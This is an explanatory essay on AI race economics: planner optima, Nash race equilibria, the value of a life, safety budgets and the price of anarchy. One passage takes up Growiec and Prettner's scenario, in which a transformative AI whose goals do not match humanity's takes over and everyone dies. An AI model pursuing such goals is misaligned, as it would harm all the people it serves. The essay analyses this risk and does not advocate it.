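# Using a social planner's optimum in AI policy when there is no global planner

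## Planners, races and the two-developer example

In welfare economics, a social planner is an imagined single decision-maker who chooses everyone's actions to maximise a stated measure of total welfare. The planner decides how much each firm produces, how much each household consumes and, in models of artificial intelligence (AI), how fast the world develops AI. Only technology and resources limit these choices, and the planner never has to persuade or pay anybody. Economists call the result the first-best optimum. Total welfare usually means the sum of everybody's payoffs, but a planner can give some people more weight than others, and different weights lead to different optima.

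Economists use a hypothetical social planner to turn the vague question of how well we could do into a maximisation problem with an answer, which they can compare with what people choose for themselves. Under some well-known conditions, a competitive market reaches an outcome that a planner could have picked. Those conditions rule out harms to bystanders, so the result gives little reason to expect markets to do as well with a technology that might cause a catastrophe.

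*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) gives an example built on earlier work by the economist Charles Jones. A planner chooses an amount of AI use, a, to maximise the utility of consumption multiplied by the probability that humanity survives. Consumption grows with AI use as e^(ga), and the probability of survival falls as e^(−σa), where g is the extra growth and σ the extra danger from each unit of AI use. As people get richer, they become less willing to risk their lives for more consumption, so the planner stops increasing AI use when a year of life is worth g/σ years of consumption.

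Currie sets g at 0.1 and σ at 0.01, which makes that ratio 10. The figure for the United States today is about 6, so the planner goes ahead, and stops at 40 units of AI use. By then consumption has grown 55-fold and the probability of survival is about 0.67. (That a benevolent planner would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction owes a good deal to the utility function, which is logarithmic in this version.)

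Other models calculate how much the planner should spend. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture, reports that in Jones's baseline calibration society should spend more than 8 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI's existential risk, even if it gives future generations no weight. Like an optimal speed or date, this budget is what a single well-meaning planner would choose if it controlled everyone's actions.

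### Why a race ends somewhere else

Currie objects that the existing literature has mostly studied the social planner, while in reality labs and nations compete. Economists describe competition using a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. When the competitors are AI developers, this can be called a race equilibrium. It describes where the developers end up, which need not be the planner's optimum, the outcome that is best for the total.

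Currie adds a second team to the model. The team with the larger sum of starting capability and AI use wins, and the loser gets a smaller share of consumption, 30 per cent smaller in the worked case. If the leader starts at least 3.6 units ahead, the planner's choice of 40 units of AI use is enough to deter the follower from racing, so the race reaches the first-best optimum. If the lead is only 1.8 units, the leader has to use 139 units to deter the follower, and the probability of survival drops to about 0.25. Expected utility is then 4.9, which is lower than both the 6.7 at the planner's optimum and the 6 with no AI.

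A race departs from the optimum for two reasons. One is an externality, a harm or benefit to others that the actor does not count. A developer that raises the chance of a catastrophe bears only part of the expected harm, and the rest falls on everyone else. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, firms and states capture much of the upside of a frontier technology and bear only a fraction of the downside. When one country pays to reduce the risk, every country is safer, so each government has a reason to hope that another will pay.

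The other force is the contest effect, which is the private gain from speed that comes only from taking a prize away from rivals and so adds nothing to the total. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models AI labs whose odds of winning a commercial prize depend on how early each one arrives. A lab improves its odds if it alone arrives a month sooner, but if every lab does, nobody's odds change. Each lab will therefore spend money or accept more danger to get a head start, although the head start is worth nothing to the labs taken together.

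Fear of the rival can add to this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models when competing actors would deploy artificial general intelligence. It finds that the actors most worried about catastrophe, and about a rival's weaker safeguards, have the strongest incentive to race. This depends on an actor believing that its own AI would be safer than the rival's. Where both are equally dangerous, worry about catastrophe slows the actors down.

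### Two developers, two speeds

A small invented game makes all this concrete. It is an illustration only: no number in it comes from data, and the units mean nothing outside it. Two developers each pick a speed, x₁ and x₂. Developer i, whose rival is developer j, receives

uᵢ = 10xᵢ − xᵢ²/2 + 2(xᵢ − xⱼ) − 3(x₁ + x₂)

The first two terms, 10xᵢ − xᵢ²/2, are the developer's own net benefit from speed. The benefit of going slightly faster starts at 10 per unit of speed and falls steadily to zero at a speed of 10, so a developer with no rival or danger to consider would choose that speed.

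The term 2(xᵢ − xⱼ) is the prize. The faster developer takes 2 from the slower one for each unit of lead, so the two prize terms always add up to zero.

The last term, 3(x₁ + x₂), is shared harm. Each unit of speed from either developer does 3 units of harm to each of them, 6 in total. One can read this term as the expected loss from an accident that would harm both developers, whoever caused it.

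To find the race equilibrium, collect the terms. Developer i's payoff becomes

uᵢ = 9xᵢ − xᵢ²/2 − 5xⱼ

The coefficient 9 is 10 of own benefit, plus 2 of prize, minus 3 of harm to itself. Developer i controls only xᵢ, and 9xᵢ − xᵢ²/2 is largest where its slope, 9 − xᵢ, is zero, so the developer picks 9 whatever the rival does. The rival picks 9 for the same reason. Each developer then gets 81 − 40.5 − 45 = −4.5, for a total of −9.

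The planner chooses both speeds to maximize the sum of the two payoffs. Each unit of x₁ reduces developer 2's payoff by 5, of which 3 is harm and 2 is prize that shifts to developer 1. The same holds in reverse for x₂, so speed xᵢ adds 9xᵢ − xᵢ²/2 − 5xᵢ, or 4xᵢ − xᵢ²/2, to the total. The slope, 4 − xᵢ, is zero at 4, so the planner picks a speed of 4 for each developer. Each then gets 36 − 8 − 20 = 8, and the total is 16.

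Both developers prefer 8 to −4.5, so both would agree to the planner's outcome if agreeing were enough to bring it about. The table gives the payoffs when each developer can choose a speed of either 4 or 9, with developer 1's payoff first.

| | Developer 2 at speed 4 | Developer 2 at speed 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 at speed 4 | 8, 8 | −17, 20.5 |
| Developer 1 at speed 9 | 20.5, −17 | −4.5, −4.5 |

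If both developers are racing at 9 and developer 1 alone slows to 4, its payoff falls from −4.5 to −17. If both are at 4 and developer 1 alone goes back to 9, its payoff rises from 8 to 20.5. Either way, developer 1 gets 12.5 more by choosing 9. Developer 2 faces the same payoffs, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off at 4, but neither will slow down alone or stay at 4 just because the other does.

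A developer also can't avoid the loss by quitting alone. If its rival keeps racing at 9, the developer that quits gets −45, because it still suffers the shared harm and loses the whole prize to its rival. Both would have been better off staying at zero, where each would get 0 instead of −4.5. Currie's race similarly leaves people worse off than they would be with no AI at all.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) claims that actual AI development has the same structure. It concludes that universal acceleration is the only Nash equilibrium, although coordinated restraint would be better for every actor, including likely winners. It argues that likely winners would benefit too because a catastrophe would spare nobody, no one knows beforehand who will win, and even a decisive lead may not last. The argument depends heavily on that uncertainty. In the table, a developer that could count on being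 the only fast one would get 20.5 and would turn down an agreement worth 8, even though mutual restraint is better for both developers than a mutual race.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called on developers to "pace the frontier", or slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis have backed the idea but have not helped to sketch the details. Their statements fit a race like the two developers', in which everyone would rather be at 4 and 4. They are weak evidence, though, because a developer that only wanted its rivals to slow down would say the same thing.

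The example leaves out a lot. The developers are identical, the model includes no one else, and they choose once, knowing all the payoffs. Each developer's best speed also doesn't depend on what the other does, which simplifies the algebra but is unusual. In Currie's model, for example, how far the leader goes depends on what it takes to deter the follower.

An authority over both developers could order a speed of 4. Nobody has that authority over AI at the end of 2026. Governments can bind developers in their own jurisdictions, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September, is voluntary. Stokel-Walker describes the job of the United Nations' new scientific panel and Global Dialogue as assessing evidence and building agreement. The United States and China have agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI,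 according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But the two countries are still competing, and President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

### What the number might be for

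So a policymaker can know the planner's optimum of 4 but have no planner to carry it out. They might still try to use it in three ways.

The most modest use of the planner's optimum is as a benchmark. The total is 16 at the optimum and −9 in the race, so racing leaves the two developers 25 worse off between them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses a planner in this way. It works out when a benevolent planner, free of competitive pressure, would deploy artificial general intelligence, in order to prove formally that the race is inefficient. Such a benchmark doesn't prescribe any action, but a government can use it to judge whether the problem is big enough to be worth a treaty.

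More ambitiously, a policymaker can use the planner's optimum, a speed of 4, as a target, and look for a tax, a liability rule or an agreement that would make two self-interested developers choose it. Once that speed is known, the planner is no longer needed, because the developers' own incentives would lead them to it.

The remaining use of the optimum is as an ideal to approach step by step. On this view, even if the whole optimum is out of reach, any move towards 4 is a gain, such as slowing one company or getting one country to regulate. This sounds like common sense, and it is probably how most people would use the number by default.

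The objection to all of these is that the number is misleading. Rivalry makes AI development hard to govern, and the planner's problem leaves rivalry out, so its solution describes a world that policymakers cannot reach. Currie's remark about competition is a mild form of this objection. A stronger form is that acting on the number will do harm, and the example shows how that could happen. A developer that follows the advice "the optimal speed is 4" while the other keeps racing ends up at −17 instead of −4.5.

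But this objection is stronger against some uses of the planner's optimum than others. It doesn't undermine the optimum as a benchmark, because the 25 is a real loss whether or not anybody can recover it. Against the optimum as a target, it is a practical objection, which a good enough tax or treaty would answer.

The problem arises in the step-by-step use. At the first-best optimum, every condition for the best outcome holds, and both developers go at 4. Suppose one condition cannot hold, say because one developer is in a country that will not regulate it. The best outcome still within reach is called the second-best optimum. Economists have known since the 1950s that keeping all the other first-best conditions does not generally lead to it. By the second-best theorem, once one condition fails, meeting the others can leave the total lower than ignoring them would.

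## Reading a computed optimum: whose welfare and which assumptions

The second-best theorem is about acting on an optimum, but a policymaker first needs to know what the number means. "Optimal" always means best for particular people, given particular choices and facts. Economists have calculated how much risk of human extinction a well-meaning planner should accept for the sake of AI. Their answers range from over 90 per cent down to about a thousandth of one per cent, and much of that spread has little to do with AI itself.

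Four things are worth finding out before using such a number:

- Whose welfare counts? It could be everyone alive, one country's citizens, the developers alone, or future people as well.
- What does the planner control? Some planners can only start or stop AI, and others can only buy safety.
- What stays fixed? Many models assume that a world without new AI is perfectly safe, or that no amount of research can make AI safer.
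- Which inputs drive the answer? A number that flips from "go" to "stop" when one guess doubles tells a policymaker mainly about the guess.

### Jones's stopping rule

This line of models starts with *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, published in a journal in 2024. The planner chooses only T, the number of years to use AI. Each year of use raises consumption by a fraction g, say 10 per cent, and brings a chance δ of ending humanity. Currie's single-planner case is the same model with logarithmic utility.

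Suppose the AI has been running for a while and the planner is considering one more year. Call consumption c, the utility of living at that level u(c), and the utility of one more dollar u′(c). Another year raises consumption by g × c, which is worth g × c × u′(c). It also brings a probability δ of losing u(c) altogether. The planner stops when the gain and the loss are equal, which means when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

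The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population and the discount rate drop out because in this version they scale the gain and the loss equally. For the United States, Jones assumes that the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth about $10 million, which is $250,000 a year, or roughly 6 times consumption per person. With g at 10 per cent and δ at 1 per cent, the planner keeps the AI running until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

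How rich that is depends on the curvature of utility, which Jones writes as γ. It measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility can grow without limit. When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, however much people consume.

| Curvature γ | Years of AI use | Consumption grows by a factor of | Accepted chance of extinction |
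|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The AI is equally productive and dangerous in every row. The risk the planner accepts falls from one in three to one in fifty only because the planner's attitude to wealth changes.

The assumed danger, δ, matters as much as the curvature of utility. If δ is 2 per cent a year, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so the planner stops using AI at once, whatever the curvature. With logarithmic utility, raising δ from 1 to 2 per cent therefore cuts the optimal use of AI from 40 years to none. Jones describes both values of δ as "completely made up".

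Rich and poor people would also choose differently. Jones observes that poorer people have more to gain from growth and would accept more risk. With γ at 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's American average, and it reaches 10 when c is 1.57. If AI raises everyone's consumption in proportion, someone living on half the average would want it to run for about 11 years and would accept an 11 per cent chance of extinction, while someone on 1.6 times the average would want it switched off today. The formula is unreliable at very low incomes, because it gives a year of life a negative value below a seventh of the American average. A single optimal T is therefore optimal only for someone with a particular income, here an average American.

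In Jones's second model, the planner faces a single risk when AI is adopted instead of a yearly one. The largest risk the planner would accept to raise growth from 2 to 10 per cent is 4.9 per cent at γ = 2. Immediate infinite consumption raises this cutoff only to 7.1 per cent, because utility has a ceiling. But if AI also halves the ordinary death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the cutoff for 10 per cent growth rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent, because longer lives can make up for the risk of losing lives better than extra consumption can.

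The discount rate dropped out of the first model, but in this second one reducing it can either raise or lower the cutoff. Giving the future much more weight lowers the cutoff for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI leaves mortality alone. If AI halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from about 30 to 91 per cent, because future people would live longer too. So caring more about future generations does not by itself determine whether the planner should be more careful.

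Jones's planner cannot spend money on safety or wait for AI to become safer, and Jones says that either option could change the answer. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that irreversible harm can justify delay in adopting a risky technology. Jones's planner also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table shows.

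### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

A planner who cannot stop AI may still be able to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, takes AI development as given and looks for the best safety budget. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a year. In the published version, Jones puts the justified investment at 5 per cent of GDP a year, depending on how effective the spending is.

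The $100,000 is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk, but nobody knows how to do that at any price. Jones's model therefore adds guesses about what money can achieve. In the baseline of the January 2025 draft, AI brings a 1 per cent risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The draft's optimum is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade.

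Changing one input at a time never takes the optimum below 5 per cent of GDP. It is 8.3 per cent if the risk is only 0.5 per cent, and 29.5 per cent if the planner also counts a future generation as large as the present one. Jones then runs 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs and no weight on future people. Average spending is 8.1 per cent of GDP, and about two-thirds of the runs call for at least 1 per cent. In the remaining third the best budget is zero, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. (The figure of 8 per cent that the Australian Treasury lecture gives as Jones's baseline is this average.)

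These shares seem inconsistent with the draft's inputs. Spending a full year's GDP, $85,000 per person, would cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and buy about $33,000 worth of safety. The draft's formula seems to count the benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. Counting all ten years of lost consumption makes the baseline optimum zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

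There is still a case for spending, but it depends more on the size of the risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. At 5 per cent, the first dollar buys about $2 worth of safety, and the corrected formula gives a budget of about 8 per cent of GDP a year. A finance ministry that wants to use any of these percentages should first decide how large it thinks the risk is and how much its spending would reduce it.

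Gan (2026) builds the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* around the second of those unknowns. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than 12 months, so that a rival cannot catch up. In Gan's scenario, safety research has to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger nearly six times. At the assumed productivity of safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months with all of a lab's computing power, so the work takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months the lab has. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. Gan also reports risk and benefit separately instead of merging them into one optimum, so readers can judge the trade-off themselves. Under one policy, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, against 75 per cent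 at full speed, and customers lose 13 per cent of five years' AI services.

### Would people prefer no transformative AI?

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much more cautious conclusion than Jones. They consider transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Their planner chooses between two worlds. In one, AI never takes over, the economy grows at 1.75 per cent a year and humanity is safe. In the other, AI takes over and growth reaches 30 per cent, but the AI's goals may not match ours, in which case everyone dies immediately.

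With a curvature of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the planner accepts the second world only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28 per cent. One passage in the paper gives this figure as 0.0028 per cent, but the results table and later discussion support 0.28. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner accepts only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. If the danger keeps growing with consumption, the planner never builds the AI.

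The tolerated risk again depends heavily on curvature, falling from 45 per cent at a curvature of 1 to about 0.001 per cent at 2. The second figure is strange, because the cutoff in Jones's one-off gamble is 4.9 per cent at the same curvature, thousands of times higher.

Most of the gap comes from the value of life. Both models depend on the level of consumption at which life is worth nothing to the person living it. Jones sets this level so that a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, in line with American policy. Growiec and Prettner set it at subsistence, and their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. At a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth 2(√C − 1) years of consumption, or about 430, where C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence. Using Jones's value of 6 in their baseline, with everything else unchanged, raises the tolerated risk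 from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent.

That doesn't make 0.28 per cent wrong. Someone who thinks the end of humanity is far worse than the sum of the individual deaths might want a high value of life in the formula. But the finding that people would rather have no transformative AI depends on the choice of that value at least as much as on anything about AI. A user who takes the $10 million figure from one model and the 0.28 per cent from the other is combining incompatible valuations.

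Growiec and Prettner's tables also show that a lower discount rate can either raise or lower the tolerated risk of immediate extinction. When the rate falls from 3 to 0.2 per cent, the tolerated risk rises from 45 to 88 per cent under logarithmic utility but falls from 0.28 to 0.08 per cent at a curvature of 1.5.

The planner's optimum depends on whose preferences set the curvature of the utility function. Growiec and Prettner prefer a curvature above 1, based on estimates of how ordinary people behave. They add that a handful of political leaders and company heads will probably make the real decision, and that these people seem unusually willing to take existential risks. A calculation with logarithmic utility, which has a curvature of 1, may be closer to what those decision-makers would choose, but that is a poor reason to call the result optimal for everyone else.

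Even with agreed inputs, the calculation can go wrong. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a blog post that calculates the best length for a pause in Jones's framework, carries a correction from August 2025. The original code had returned local optima, which are better than similar choices but not the best overall. With the new code, a pause was worthwhile in some cases.

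### Is standing still safe?

Jones, Growiec and Prettner all compare AI with a world in which humanity faces no extinction risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) drops that assumption, and the trade-off between growth and survival can then disappear.

They begin with dangers that come from having a technology, such as the nuclear weapons that already exist. Each level of technology carries some yearly chance of catastrophe, and the total risk depends on how many years the world spends at each level. Suppose the world has to pass through levels that carry a 1 per cent risk a year before it reaches safe ones. If this takes 50 years, the chance of a catastrophe is 39 per cent. At double the speed it takes 25 years, and the chance is 22 per cent. If the world stops halfway, it faces the 1 per cent risk every year indefinitely, so a catastrophe is eventually certain.

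The argument depends on the world eventually becoming safer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect this. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a planner gives up more consumption for safety. Risk first rises with technology and then falls. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner, and it also makes the future more valuable, which is a reason to take more care now.

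This result can support an argument for faster AI only if several conditions hold. One is that the acceleration is balanced, meaning that everything that affects risk speeds up together. In one of the paper's examples, dangerous technology speeds up while safeguards improve at their old pace, and the chance of long-run survival drops to zero.

The danger must also come from having the technology. If it comes from developing each new system, going faster only brings the same risks forward. If haste also makes each step more dangerous, going faster raises the total risk. Suppose that doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk from 1 to 4 per cent. Then the 50-year passage takes 25 years, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 39 to 63 per cent. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper, quotes a later version in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this can limit the safest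 growth rate. They maintain that the rate stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger, and conclude that it is typically positive and may easily be high.

The last condition matters most where there is no planner. Safety improves with wealth in this model because somebody weighs consumption against risk for all of society and acts on the result. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say acceleration can increase risk if policy fails badly enough. Rival developers who ignore most of the harm they cause are a fair example of such a failure.

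How much all this weakens the cautious models depends on how dangerous the world is without new AI. Growiec and Prettner estimate that humanity would survive at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural hazards, and that nuclear and biological weapons might cut this by a factor of ten or a hundred. Even if they cut it a hundredfold, a ten-year delay would add only a few tenths of a percentage point to the risk of extinction, which is small compared with an AI risk of 1 per cent a year. The added risk would be larger if AI systems were already dangerous when the delay began, since a pause in development would not remove the danger from existing systems.

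### World, national and joint-profit optima

The planners discussed so far mostly act for humanity, or for an average American standing in for it, but a government acts for its own citizens. A programme that lowers the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would save, on average, 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people, about 34,000 of them American. At $10 million per life, a world planner would pay up to $8 trillion for it, and an American planner up to $340 billion. If the programme costs $1 trillion, the world planner would fund it and the American planner would not, even though they agree about the danger.

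Valuing every life at $10 million is also a choice. Governments often base the value of a life on what people can afford to pay for safety, which puts a lower value on the lives of the poor. A world planner who followed that practice would pay less than $8 trillion.

The same issue arises with future people. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only people now alive, who will eventually die if nobody builds a superintelligence that could extend their lives. On that basis, Bostrom finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off makes the best date for superintelligence earlier still. According to a note with the online version, the analysis omits the perspective of minimising existential risk, so it doesn't identify the best timeline all things considered.

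The narrowest planner looks after the developers alone. What the developers would choose together to maximise their combined payoff is the joint-profit optimum, and papers sometimes call it the social optimum. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, for example, the "social planner" counts the cost of ruin twice, once for each of the two competitors, and gives no weight to anyone else. (Gan's model of the commercial race has a different benchmark again, a common rule, which is a limit that binds every developer equally.)

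In the two-developer example, a speed of 4 is both the planner's optimum and the joint-profit optimum, because the developers are the only people in it. If there are also outsiders, and each unit of speed from either developer does them 1 unit of harm, speed xᵢ adds 3xᵢ − xᵢ²/2 to the total instead of 4xᵢ − xᵢ²/2. The planner's optimum is then a speed of 3.

If the developers are in different countries and half of the outsiders live in each, a national planner for country 1 controls only its own developer. It maximizes that developer's payoff, 9x₁ − x₁²/2 − 5x₂, minus half a unit of harm to its own residents for each unit of speed. The slope of this total with respect to x₁ is 9 − 0.5 − x₁, so the planner picks x₁ = 8.5.

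| Whose welfare counts | What the decision-maker controls | Chosen speed |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | Its own speed | 9 |
| One country, with its developer and half the outsiders | Its own developer's speed | 8.5 |
| Both developers (joint-profit optimum) | Both speeds | 4 |
| Everyone (world optimum) | Both speeds | 3 |

At a speed of 3, the developers get 15 between them and the outsiders lose 6, for a total of 9. At 4, the developers get 16 but the outsiders lose 8, for a total of 8. The developers would therefore welcome an agreement to go at 4 and resist going down to 3. With a conscientious national planner in each country, both countries go at 8.5 and the total is about −21, which is much worse than at 3 or 4 but better than the −27 of the unrestrained race.

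Even the world optimum of 3 depends on the planner's weights. If the outsiders are poor and the planner counts each unit of harm to them double, the optimum falls to 2. If the harm occurs in 50 years and the planner discounts it at 3 per cent a year, each unit counts for only 0.22 and the optimum rises to about 3.8, almost what the developers would choose for themselves.

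## Measuring what the race costs and finding the cause

A policymaker who knows whose welfare an optimum measures can compare that optimum with the outcome of the race. The usual measure is the price of anarchy, the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the total cost at the planner's optimum. A ratio of 1 means rivalry adds no cost, while a ratio of 2 means it can double the total.

The measure comes from computer science. In *Worst-case Equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) asked how much performance the internet loses because its users act selfishly and nobody directs the traffic. In their simplest case, two people each send one unit of traffic over either of two identical links. If both choose by tossing a coin, neither can do better by changing only their own plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Half the time they pick the same link, which then carries 2 units, and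 otherwise each link carries 1, so the busier link carries 1.5 on average. A planner would give each person a different link, so the busier link would carry only 1. The ratio of the two loads is 1.5.

The two people might also settle on separate links without a planner, since that is an equilibrium too. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou still use the worst equilibrium because they want to measure how much worse the outcome can be without any coordination, and reaching the better equilibrium would require some.

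Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017), in *When Is Selfish Routing Bad?*, trace the name "price of anarchy" to a 2001 paper by Papadimitriou, and the best-known example to the economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote about two roads in 1920. Suppose 1,000 drivers want to get from one town to the next. A wide road always takes an hour, and a narrow one takes x/1,000 hours when x drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so everybody takes it, and the drivers spend 1,000 hours between them. A planner would minimise

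x × x/1,000 + (1,000 − x)

which is smallest at x = 500. Half the drivers then take an hour and half take 30 minutes, for a total of 750 hours. The price of anarchy is 1,000/750, or 4/3.

In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) compared total travel time when drivers choose their own routes with the minimum possible. They proved that the worst possible ratio between the two is 4/3 in any road network where delays rise in a straight line with traffic. If delays can rise more steeply, the ratio has no upper limit. Real roads seem to do better than the worst case. For a standard model of the roads in Sioux Falls, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues calculate a ratio of about 1.005 at typical traffic levels, so selfish driving there wastes about half a per cent of travel time.

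### Ratios, differences and shares

The ratio suits traffic because travel times are always positive. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues have to assume that the optimal cost is above zero. *Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium in capacity allocation game for self-managed networks* (2012) states the general condition that all payoffs must have the same sign.

Models of AI races easily break that condition. In the two-developer example, the total is 16 at the optimum and −9 in the race. Dividing one by the other gives about −1.8 or −0.6, depending on the order, and neither ratio is meaningful.

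Adding a constant to make both totals positive doesn't help, because the ratio then depends on the constant. Suppose each developer also earns 5 from a business unrelated to AI. The totals become 26 and 1, for a ratio of 26. If each earns 50 instead, the totals are 116 and 91 and the ratio is 1.3, although the race is the same. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), a paper on traffic control, makes this point about constants and proposes measuring everybody's gain from a meaningful reference point. That works if the equilibrium is better than the reference point. For an AI race, the natural reference point is a world without the new AI, and the two developers' race is worse than that.

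Even where the ratio exists, it can be misleading. In Currie's close race, the ratio of expected utilities is only about 1.4, similar to the ratio for Pigou's roads, but the probability of survival drops from 0.67 to 0.25.

Subtracting is safer than taking a ratio, because the two developers lose 25 by racing with or without the other business. But the difference still depends on how much each person's payoff counts. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) shows that rescaling one player's utility changes the price of anarchy, and rescaling changes the difference too. If developer 2's payoff counts double, the planner stops developer 1 and runs developer 2 at a speed of 6.5, and the difference grows from 25 to about 56.

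For a catastrophe, it is often clearer to subtract its probability under the planner from its probability under the race. In Currie's model, the race adds 42 percentage points to the chance of extinction. A minister can understand that figure without knowing what a utility function is, and people who disagree about the value of a life can still agree on it. But it leaves out the benefits of AI, so it can't show when a policy is too restrictive, and anyone who judged policies by it alone would ban the technology.

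A policymaker who is comparing policies can also calculate the share of the gap that each one closes:

(total under the policy − total in the race) / (total at the optimum − total in the race)

When both developers go at speed x, the total is 8x − x². If a treaty holds both of them to 6, the total is 12, so the treaty closes 21 of the 25, or 84 per cent. This share stays the same if someone adds a constant to every payoff or changes the unit. It doesn't show how large the gap is, so a treaty could close 84 per cent of it and still recover very little. It also doesn't show whether a policy slows the developers too little or too much. A speed limit of 8 and a complete ban both give a total of zero, so both close 36 per cent of the gap.

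### Does more danger slow the race?

A large gap shows that the race is wasteful, but a government also needs to know what drives the developers past the optimum. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan of Macquarie University, argues that even a great danger doesn't restrain them.

In the model, either of two players can deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). The one that does so first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability p the AGI is safe and worth V, and the other player, the follower, gets a share S of that value. With probability 1 − p there is a catastrophe, which costs each player D. The expected payoffs are

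Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

A player races if it would rather lead than follow. The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − p)D, is in both payoffs, so it cancels when Tan sets them equal. Players race whenever V is above

I / ((1 − 2S)p)

and the size of the catastrophe has no effect on that threshold.

It does affect how large V must be for deploying to make sense. The leader's own payoff is positive only if V is above (I + (1 − p)D) / ((1 − S)p). The planner counts the harm to both players, which raises the threshold to (I + 2(1 − p)D) / p. The table gives all three thresholds when deploying costs 1, the follower gets nothing and the AGI has a 0.8 chance of being safe.

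| Cost of a catastrophe to each player | Players race if V is above | Leader breaks even if V is above | Planner breaks even if V is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 51.25 |

Suppose the AGI is worth 3 and each player loses 10 in a catastrophe. The leader can expect 2.4 − 2 − 1 = −0.6, and the follower −2. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but a player that expects the other to deploy would rather lead and lose 0.6 than follow and lose 2. If each player loses 100 in a catastrophe, the payoffs are −18.6 and −20, and leading is still better by 1.4. Tan calls the AGI values between the first two thresholds the suicide region, because players deploy there at an expected loss. Raising the loss from 10 to 100 widens the region from 2.5 to 25 units.

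The planner's threshold in the table is probably too low. It marks where deploying now beats never deploying if p stays fixed, but Tan assumes that safety research raises p over time. At V = 7 and D = 10, deploying at once gives the two players a total of 0.6. If they could raise p to 0.9 by waiting, they would get 3.3. A planner that can wait would therefore often do so even above the threshold, so the race is further from the optimum than the table suggests.

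Tan infers that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would slow the race only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making the leader liable or requiring it to share the prize.

### Testing the assumption that waiting protects no one

The cancellation depends on the follower's payoff, which assumes that the other player is certain to deploy an AGI exactly as dangerous as the one the follower held back, so waiting protects no one. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds its fire can expect peace to continue. Its payoff from waiting is therefore about zero, and the threshold for a first strike rises with the damage a war would do.

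AI developers may be somewhere in between. Suppose that a player thinks its rival will deploy with probability q if it waits, and that otherwise nobody will. If the follower gets no prize, the threshold for deploying is

(I + (1 − q)(1 − p)D) / p

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Threshold if a catastrophe costs 10 | Threshold if a catastrophe costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
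| 90% | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 13.75 |
| 0% | 3.75 | 26.25 |

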